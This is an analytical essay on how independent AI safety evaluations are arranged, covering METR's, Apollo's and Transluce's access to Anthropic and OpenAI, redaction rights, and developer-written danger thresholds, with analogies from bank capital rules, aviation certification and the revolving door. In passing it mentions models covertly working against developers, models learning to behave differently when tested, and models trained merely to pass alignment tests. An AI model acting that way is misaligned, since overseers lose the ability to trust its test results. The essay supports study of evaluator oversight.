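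Anthropic announced the new terms on 15 October. They give six METR staff company hardware, office space and use of internal tools on nearly the same basis as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis but can still redact it.

### The redacted assessment of November 2026

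Three weeks later, METR published its findings on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work had begun in August, before the new terms. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR took no fee, as in its other work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

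METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different methods, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

The best evidence on which end of the range to believe is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

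These rights are worth having because anyone who reads the notice will know that the published evidence is incomplete. Doctors didn't know this about the published evidence on antidepressants. But outsiders still can't redo the analysis. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second expert's reading would help most with ambiguous evidence of this kind.

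METR's access let it compare Anthropic's public and private estimates. In August, Anthropic publicly estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in private. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above 2x plausible. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

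The public sentence was arguably true, but only readers of both versions could have known what it left out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but adds that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then.

### OpenAI's four agreements

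Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November the company announced its first agreements, with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of the four are to examine the following:

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones; relevant training data; monitoring systems; some researchers |
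| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers; selected tests and transcripts |

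The fourth, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little independent judgment of them.

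METR may set its own priorities within the training run and access that OpenAI has agreed to. Transluce may ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises a public account of what Transluce requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected the conclusions. OpenAI also approves each member of the Transluce team beforehand and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but a company could interpret "conflict" too broadly to keep out a known critic.

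**Conversations with staff.** Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Its members may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

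The rule matters because outside assessors don't know what to ask for. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was down for a week, the assessor knows which log to request. Employees may be cautious even with permission. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that their dismissal from OpenAI frightened colleagues who worked with outside safety groups.

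**Attestation.** Apollo can't publish a claim based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In the lunch example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. There is a decent argument for this rule, since employees can be wrong and a stray remark should not become a published finding. Still, the rule gives OpenAI some control over the evidence it is least likely to have written down.

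**Redaction.** OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. That limit depends on OpenAI's motive, which outsiders can't observe. Nearly everything inside a frontier developer is confidential, so OpenAI could usually give an honest reason for cutting an embarrassing passage. Apollo is allowed to explain how the cuts affect its conclusions, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" and treats as an essential part of the agreement.

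Transluce may examine at least one unreleased internal model but may not publish results about it, which is the most restrictive of the published terms. If the worst dangers arise before release, as Apollo argues, the public will learn nothing from Transluce about the models that pose them. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. The same committee hears the final appeal in disputes about access and redaction, so these disputes stay inside the organisation being assessed.

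OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to the principles it issued in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

The agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz says the same of the programme as a whole, but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them. OpenAI, like Anthropic, points to the lack of standards, and it told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has agreed with Transluce to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027.

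The pledge was also an odd standard, because ordinary employees see a great deal but may publish almost none of it. Apollo and Transluce see less, but they can publish their conclusions and say what OpenAI stopped them from showing. Someone who wanted to hide a problem might fear that right to publish more than an employee's access.

### Two ways to judge an arrangement

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard by Stosz and colleagues that sets minimum operating conditions for an outside evaluation. It requires:

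- technical access that at least lets the evaluator put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally includes the model's internals
- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- freedom to decide the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results

Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot. The pilot's access to models looks well above the minimum. The fourth condition is harder to meet because OpenAI can request redactions and results about internal models cannot be published.

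AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time and assumes the evaluator already has access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an evaluator can get adequate access on its own terms and keep it. Its PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence) splits power into design authority, which is the right to decide what to test and how, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

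Researchers applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and to three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. In one 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Across the African projects, evaluators who had authority over the design of an evaluation but not over its infrastructure were never more than partly independent.

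That result follows partly from how Adan and colleagues define independence. Their definition requires, among other things, that evaluators can sustain their work and test aggressively without risking their access, which evaluators who borrow the equipment can hardly do. The sample is also small, at twelve projects, and comes from a setting very different from a frontier developer's.

The distinction is still useful because it identifies what would have to change. METR has much of the design authority in its OpenAI assessment, while OpenAI controls the model, the records and the premises. PAAI treats a charitable grant as money the evaluator controls, and a provider's free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that measure, the donations METR receives help. But donors can't buy METR the right to stay at OpenAI, so more funding wouldn't fix its main weakness.

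### Protecting secrets without a veto

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. Describing an unpatched security flaw helps attackers, and explaining how a tester got a model to assist with a biological weapon helps somebody build one. Anthropic also regards information about its computing power and training as commercially sensitive. Its reason for the November redactions is not only commercial, since anyone who thinks AI development is moving too fast should hesitate to publish a method that would speed up Anthropic's rivals. But the same redaction protects both the public and Anthropic's lead, and a reader can't tell which purpose led to it.

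Having the evaluator check a developer's redactions helps prevent abuse, but the public must then trust the evaluator's judgment in place of the developer's. METR (2025) checked the redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found them justified on balance and accurately marked. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of a later sabotage report and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

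*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that trust of this kind is premature. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because accountants agree on what the numbers mean. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to pass it. Experts therefore need to debate the evidence in public before anyone can certify it. Cotra's argument is stronger for contested judgments, such as the pace of research at Anthropic, than for plain facts, such as whether a monitor was switched on.

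Older fields protect companies' secrets without letting the companies decide what gets published. The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs and decides which passages to black out as trade secrets. Turner's team relied on those reviews. AI has no equivalent agency, but a developer and an evaluator could name an outside arbitrator in their contract and accept that person's ruling on each disputed passage. Bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, but this does less harm than it would in AI because the examiners report to an authority that can act on the findings.

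Delaying publication of a security flaw usually makes it unnecessary to delete the finding. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes, whether or not the company is ready. OpenAI's request for time to make repairs would be harmless on those terms, but it becomes a veto over publication if OpenAI decides when the repair is finished.

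The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators have secrets too, since a developer who sees the test questions can train a model to answer them. It explores cryptography and secure hardware as ways to protect both sides. In principle, a sealed computer could run the evaluator's private test on the developer's private model and release only the score. That would work for a fixed test with a numerical result, but not for the interviews, internal messages and training records that embedded evaluators want most. For those, what the public learns still depends on the wording of the contract.

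## Who writes the test and sets the pass mark

An evaluator can be well informed, financially independent and free to publish, and still have no effect on a company that controls the test and its pass mark. Suppose a model scores 65 on a test of how much it would help an amateur make a biological weapon. A threshold of 60 would require the developer to add safeguards, but if the developer has set the threshold at 70, it can release the model without them. Large banks have had this kind of influence over their own safety rules since the 2000s, and economists have measured how they used it.

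### Banks that calculated their own capital requirements

A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators set a minimum for each loan. In simplified form:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × size of the loan

Under Basel I, a 1988 international agreement, an ordinary company loan had a risk weight of 100%. A €100 million loan therefore required €8 million of capital, however risky the borrower was. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate the weight with their own statistical models. The main input is the bank's estimate of how likely the borrower is to default within a year.

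If a bank's model halves the risk weight, the required capital also halves, to €4 million. The bank can then lend twice as much on the same capital, but a €5 million loss would exceed what it had set aside for the loan.

German banks had to show supervisors that they had used a model internally for at least three years and that it predicted defaults accurately. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and the supervisors had no comparable models of their own.

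*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested the results with German loan records from 2008 to 2012. Banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. A company could therefore have loans from two banks, one whose estimate of the company's default risk determined the bank's capital requirement and one whose estimate did not yet do so. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that determined capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not, even though both banks were predicting the same event and their estimates should have been similar on average.

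If regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the loans under the new system. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they reported.

Banks understated the risk most for the safest-looking borrowers, where a small cut in the default estimate saved the most capital. In an example from an earlier version of their paper, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) calculate that lowering a default estimate from 1% to 0.5% cuts the risk weight by about 30 percentage points, while lowering it from 3% to 2.5% cuts it by only 8. The gap between requirements and losses was also wider under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs.

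Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in a borrower's estimate when an existing loan moved to the new system. The models did worse on loans made after the reform, perhaps because loan officers had learned which borrowers the models scored too favorably. None of this required anyone to falsify a number, so a supervisor who looked for tampering would have found little.

US data show a similar pattern. When several banks share one large loan, each reports its own estimate of the borrower's default risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared estimates from 15 banks and found that those with the least capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate, tended to report less risk. The difference could change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by as much as 33%, though slides with the same title on the same research put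 the maximum at 20%. The bias was concentrated in loans to private companies, where outsiders have less information to contradict a bank. Greater optimism among banks short of capital doesn't easily explain that on its own.

Regulators still let banks use their own models but limited how far the models could lower their capital requirements. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, agreed that a bank's total risk-weighted assets under its own models must be at least 72.5% of the figure from the standard formula. The standard formula is cruder than a good model, but it is useful as a floor because the bank didn't write it.

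### Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators go further than bank supervisors by letting a manufacturer's employees make some official findings. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of Boeing's engineers to certify on its behalf that a design meets the rules. Boeing pays these engineers, and it also selected them when it developed the 737 MAX.

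The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down after a reading from a single sensor. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that if the software activated by mistake, the pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. On that assumption the failure did not count as catastrophic, so the much stricter rules for catastrophic failures did not apply. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee found that some of the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA knew about this test, but found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

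The failure came from an assumption that determined which test the software had to pass, and that the FAA had not examined for itself. Delegation alone doesn't explain it, because the FAA had relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades while flying became much safer. In 2020, Congress barred the FAA from delegating certain findings about critical systems until the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

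### Danger thresholds written by AI developers

Frontier developers write the equivalent assumptions in their safety frameworks. These documents set out which capabilities would be dangerous, how the company will test for them and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

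Developers disagree about which risks need a test. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

Anthropic keeps a public log of its revisions, which makes its policy the easiest to study. Anthropic (2026) lists these changes, among others:

| Date | Earlier rule | Revised rule |
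|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test models every three months | Test every six months |
| March 2025 | No separate threshold for helping state weapons programmes | New threshold for substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes |
| May 2025 | Security standard need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It need not stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insider |
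| February 2026 | Extra duties once a model could replace an entry-level remote researcher | Extra duties once AI doubles the pace of AI progress |

Some of these revisions made the policy stricter, and Anthropic gave reasons for others. For example, it lengthened the testing interval after completing one round three days late, and said that rushing lowered the quality of tests. But the May 2025 revision narrowed the security standard eight days before Anthropic first put it into effect.

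The February 2026 revision is the most revealing because Anthropic had just applied the old threshold. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The company admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it removed the threshold and kept only the higher one. The same revision dropped language implying that Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough.

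A company might have done this to avoid an inconvenient finding, or because its measure had proved unworkable, which is the explanation Anthropic (2026) gave. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available.

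The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could mean expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund cite this as one of Anthropic's justifications for revising the policy. They viewed the revision negatively at first but became more positive, partly because Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place and promised regular reports on overall risk. They still concluded that the company would be "grading its own homework".

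Anthropic's current research threshold shows how much discretion a company keeps when it writes its own measure. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts the threshold as met if the company observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress and automated research is a plausible cause. Progress compounds, so doubling the rate squares the gain. If computing power and algorithms together normally make training nine times as effective in a year, the threshold is an 81-fold gain in a year. Anthropic must estimate the normal rate, the current rate and the share due to AI, mostly from data that only it holds.

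The word "expects" makes this threshold easier to cross than one based only on observation, so a company does not always write its rules in its own favour. But some of METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up were above a factor of two and others below it, so whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold can depend on the method used.

### How company measures become law

Legislators have built on these frameworks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The state itself defined a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. But the developer still chooses the tests for whether its model could contribute to one, and it may revise its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. The state can penalize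 a developer for violating its framework, but the law does little to prevent the developer from writing a weak framework.

The European Union's AI Act leaves a similar gap. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but it says little about what those protocols should contain. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that this leaves the providers to define the evaluation. They add that regulators avoid specifying more because a detailed test written into law could be obsolete within months. El Filali works for G42, an AI company, but the wording of the Act supports the argument about providers.

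Two other documents are meant to supply the missing detail, and industry had a part in both.

**Technical standards.** A committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is drafting standards for high-risk AI systems. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the EU AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. Companies can spare engineers who know the technology, while a small charity may struggle to pay for years of meetings. A majority of seats lets companies shape the details before any public authority sees a draft, though it doesn't prove that the resulting standards favour industry.

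Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission published in July 2025. About a thousand people and organisations took part, but Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that model providers had received dedicated workshops with the drafters. Under the code, each provider of the most capable models writes its own safety framework, including the criteria for which risks are acceptable. The Commission's AI Office can challenge those criteria, a check that a purely voluntary policy lacks.

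*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in submissions of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This complicates the idea that companies simply overwhelm officials with technical material. The citation counts do not show whose comments changed a rule or what companies said in private meetings. They also reveal little about influence through a company's published framework, which legislators can copy without receiving any comments.

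*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) contrasts AI with most industries, where experts and affected groups agree on a standard before evaluators check products against it. In AI, the evaluations came first, and companies and officials often treat them as if they were agreed standards. The companies that sell AI also design many of the evaluations, advertise the scores and cite them in arguments about regulation. Since nobody has agreed which test suits which purpose, a company can choose the tests on which it scores well.

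They base their argument on companies' statements and the history of standards, and don't measure how biased any particular test is. One of their examples also has an innocent explanation. They quote Amodei's testimony to the US Senate that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy", and interpret it as a reason to delay regulation and put industry's expertise at the centre. The testimony did serve that purpose, but it was also accurate, and Amodei was asking for public money to improve the tests. When the science is weak, a company has an honest reason to keep its rules flexible, but the same flexibility also helps a company that wants to avoid an unwelcome result.

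Using an outside auditor doesn't by itself prevent developers from setting the pass mark. Kalkar and colleagues observe that many US bills on independent verification acknowledge that standards aren't settled and rely on existing guidance. If that guidance came from developers, even an impartial auditor would apply their pass mark.

### Goodhart's law and measures that decay

Even a good test written by a neutral body will deteriorate once companies have a reason to pass it. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when officials use them for control. The general version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure becomes less informative when people aim at it.

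Suppose a developer can raise a model's safety score by ten points either by spending six months fixing the cause of the dangerous behaviour or by spending a week training the model on examples that resemble the test. If nothing depends on the score, the developer has little reason to choose the shortcut, and a higher score usually means a safer model. If permission to sell the model depends on the score, the shortcut lets the developer start selling almost six months sooner. Scores then rise across the industry but become a less reliable measure of safety. The German banks' default estimates became less accurate in much the same way once capital requirements depended on them.

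Urs Gasser and colleagues propose a response in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). They compare AI testing with the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the company's cars ran software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but an AI model can learn to behave differently during a test without anyone at its developer intending it.

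Gasser and colleagues argue that better tests only buy time, so the overseers should also monitor the tests themselves. They would have a standing body, such as a regulator or a standards organisation, look for signs of decay:

- Scores suddenly approach the maximum.
- The leading models become hard to tell apart.
- Scores improve but results in real use do not.
- Test questions turn up in training data.

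Every major test would also have a sunset clause, so it would lapse unless reviewers confirmed that it still measured what it was meant to measure. Using several evaluators with different incentives would make it harder for one company to influence them all.

The third sign is the most valuable and the hardest to observe. German researchers could show that the banks' estimates were wrong by comparing them with whether thousands of borrowers actually defaulted. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. Gasser and colleagues also cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that methods for monitoring AI systems after release were still underdeveloped.

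Sunset clauses also risk capture, because each review gives companies another chance to argue for an easier test. Anthropic's removal of its research threshold could look like the kind of learning Gasser and colleagues want. Such changes would be easier to judge if developers had to run the old and new measures side by side for a time and publish both results. US banks went through a similar "parallel run", in which they remained bound by the old capital rules until regulators approved their new models.

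### Whether outsiders know enough to write the tests

Developers can reply that nobody else could do this work well. They know how they trained a model, which prompts bring out its full abilities and where it has misbehaved. An outsider's test might miss a danger or raise a false alarm. A bad official test could also be worse than a good private one, because every company would have to optimise for it.

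The argument is strong for the design of tests but weaker for the pass mark. Knowing how a model works helps a developer estimate the chance of a disaster, but it gives the developer no special authority to decide how large a chance the public should accept. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise have lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need independent verification. Government laboratories also know more than developers about some biological and nuclear threats, and can use classified information to design tests.

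Regulators can use a company's expertise without letting the company make the final decision. For example, before a drug trial begins, the FDA can object to the outcome the company plans to measure. Similarly, an AI developer could propose tests and thresholds before training a model, and an outside body could accept them, reject them or add others. The developer could suggest changes later, but it couldn't make them alone after seeing the score.

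Comparison can expose bias even when the overseer knows less than the companies. Plosser and Santos could see which banks consistently reported less risk than others on the same loan, without knowing more about any borrower than the banks did. Developers could make a similar comparison possible by testing one another's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own alignment tests on the other's public models. A regulator that collected such results regularly could see whose tests were unusually lenient, though it would miss any weakness that all the developers shared.

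Anthropic concedes much of the case in its own policy, writing that the best arrangement would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. These third parties would need people who can tell a rigorous test from a convenient one, but most people with that skill work for the developers or hope to.

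## Staff, careers and shared outlook

Most people who can judge a frontier model have worked for a developer, would consider working for one, or have friends who do. A company can benefit from these ties without paying or threatening anybody. An evaluator may soften a finding to protect their chances of a future job, or may have absorbed so many of the company's assumptions that the softer finding seems correct.

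### What the hope of a job does to an examiner

Economists have two theories about the revolving door, the movement of staff between an industry and the bodies that examine it. One is that examiners go easy on companies that might hire them. The other is that examiners are strict or unusually accurate, because employers pay well for people who understand the rules and can find problems. Researchers have tested the theories by following examiners' careers.

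The clearest evidence of favours comes from credit analysts. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated, and compared their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but did not favour the other companies they rated. The inflated ratings also matched market measures of credit quality less well, which is not what we would expect if the analysts had wanted to join these companies because they saw strengths that other agencies had missed. The data cover only analysts who got the job, so they don't show how many others inflated ratings in the hope of an offer they never received.

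Elisabeth Kempf found support for both theories in *The Job Rating Game* (2020), which followed Moody's analysts who rated securitised debt between 2000 and 2009. Investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, so a reputation for leniency was not how analysts got banking jobs. But those analysts lost their advantage in accuracy when they rated securities that their future employers had underwritten. An examiner with an excellent average record can therefore still be unreliable about one company. The hiring pattern doesn't prove that ambition made anyone more careful, because banks may recruit people who were already good.

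Patent examiners resemble AI evaluators more closely, because both judge technical claims that few outsiders understand. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann reported in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms the examiners might have wanted to join.

Bank regulators seem to fit the skill theory better. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used published CVs to trace the careers of US federal and state regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what would be expected if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. Their explanation, which they call "regulatory schooling", is that tough, complicated rules raise the value of people who know them. This gives regulators a reason to prefer complicated rules, which has its own drawbacks. The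 study also compared states and periods rather than individual examiners, so it could have missed favours to particular banks.

Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad looked up the later jobs of 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood-disease drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for the drug industry. These figures, published in 2016, show how common the move is, but not whether the reviewers had been lenient, because Bien and Prasad did not compare the reviewers' decisions with anyone else's.

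How close regulators are to leaving office may matter as much as the job they take next. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, reports that commissioners who later joined industry became more supportive of it during their final year in office.

Whether evaluators improve their job prospects more by doing favours or by showing skill should depend on how many employers there are. Suppose an accurate but damaging finding lowers an evaluator's chance of an offer from the examined developer by 8 percentage points, but raises the chance of an offer from every other employer by 1 point because it shows skill. With 20 other employers, the evaluator can expect 0.12 more offers by reporting the finding, but with five, 0.03 fewer. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so the reassuring evidence from banking may not apply. However, developers'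 safety teams, government institutes and nonprofits may value someone who finds what others missed.

The evaluators' own rules deal poorly with this problem. Under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, evaluators disclose whether anyone on the team simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that a person who left the developer last month or is considering an offer from it can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

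Bak-Coleman found examples of both gaps. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR was credited on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for those talks, so METR disclosed more than the checklist required. But readers still have to guess how much to discount the findings, which they would not have to do if METR had taken the evaluator off the assessment.

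### How regulators come to think like banks

Examiners can also favour an industry without wanting to work in it. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture in his chapter on the years before the financial crisis in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). He argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as members of their own group, people of high status, and people in their social networks. A regulator who used to be a banker may find a banker's explanation more convincing than a consumer group's complaint, even if the two are equally well argued.

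This is hard to prove, because a regulator may agree with an industry for good reasons. A test would have to check whether the same argument persuades regulators more when it comes from an insider.

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised several of the largest US banks, asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor and former banker, to examine what had gone wrong before the financial crisis. The review came close to diagnosing cultural capture at the New York Fed. Staff described a culture that prized consensus, discouraged people from speaking up and deferred to the banks. One employee said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Examiners also relied on the banks' cooperation for information and risked losing it if they confronted them.

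Beim's report relied on interviews after a disaster, when staff had reasons to blame the culture rather than their own judgment, and it had no better-run regulator for comparison. It still matters for the case for structural separation because the examiners had most of the formal independence that AI evaluators lack, yet by their own account they deferred to the banks. They were public servants whom no bank could dismiss, and they had an enforcement agency behind them.

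Hiring new staff didn't easily change this. The New York Fed hired more specialist examiners after the report and assigned one of them, Carmen Segarra, to Goldman Sachs in 2011. She concluded that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and lost her job within months. She alleged that her superiors had pressed her to change the finding, and later released secret recordings of meetings. The New York Fed said it had fired her over her performance, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whose account was right. Her case makes Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to supervisors placed inside banks less reassuring.

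The best interview evidence on regulatory capture in AI predates embedded evaluators. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024. Cultural capture through status came up in 7 of them and control of information in 9, while the revolving door was not among the six channels mentioned most often. These counts don't measure how strong each channel was, and the questions concerned policymakers rather than evaluators. Still, status plausibly matters in a field where officials often ask famous researchers and executives to explain the technology.

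### METR's ties to the companies it assesses

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some of those companies' staff. The Impact Job's *All Employers* describes Constellation as a workspace in Berkeley, California, that more than 200 people from nonprofits, universities, industry and government use each week. Dozens of past participants in Constellation's programmes have taken safety jobs at organisations such as METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the American and British government institutes. People who will evaluate models and people who will build them therefore meet early in their careers.

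SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure and argues that it understates the problem. Gyges writes that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

Gyges also traces connections through a philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. It funded the research centre that METR spun out of. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects an unspoken understanding that the money would reach METR, but concedes this is unproven.

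OpenAI has similar links to METR. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. By that account, he was not on the board while his spouse was investigating the company, but the reply leaves open when the couple knew the appointment was possible.

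METR's defenders can point to its published criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports in May and November. METR could easily have avoided making them if it wanted to protect its friends. It also says on its website that it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. A former employee knows which records exist and which explanations are implausible.

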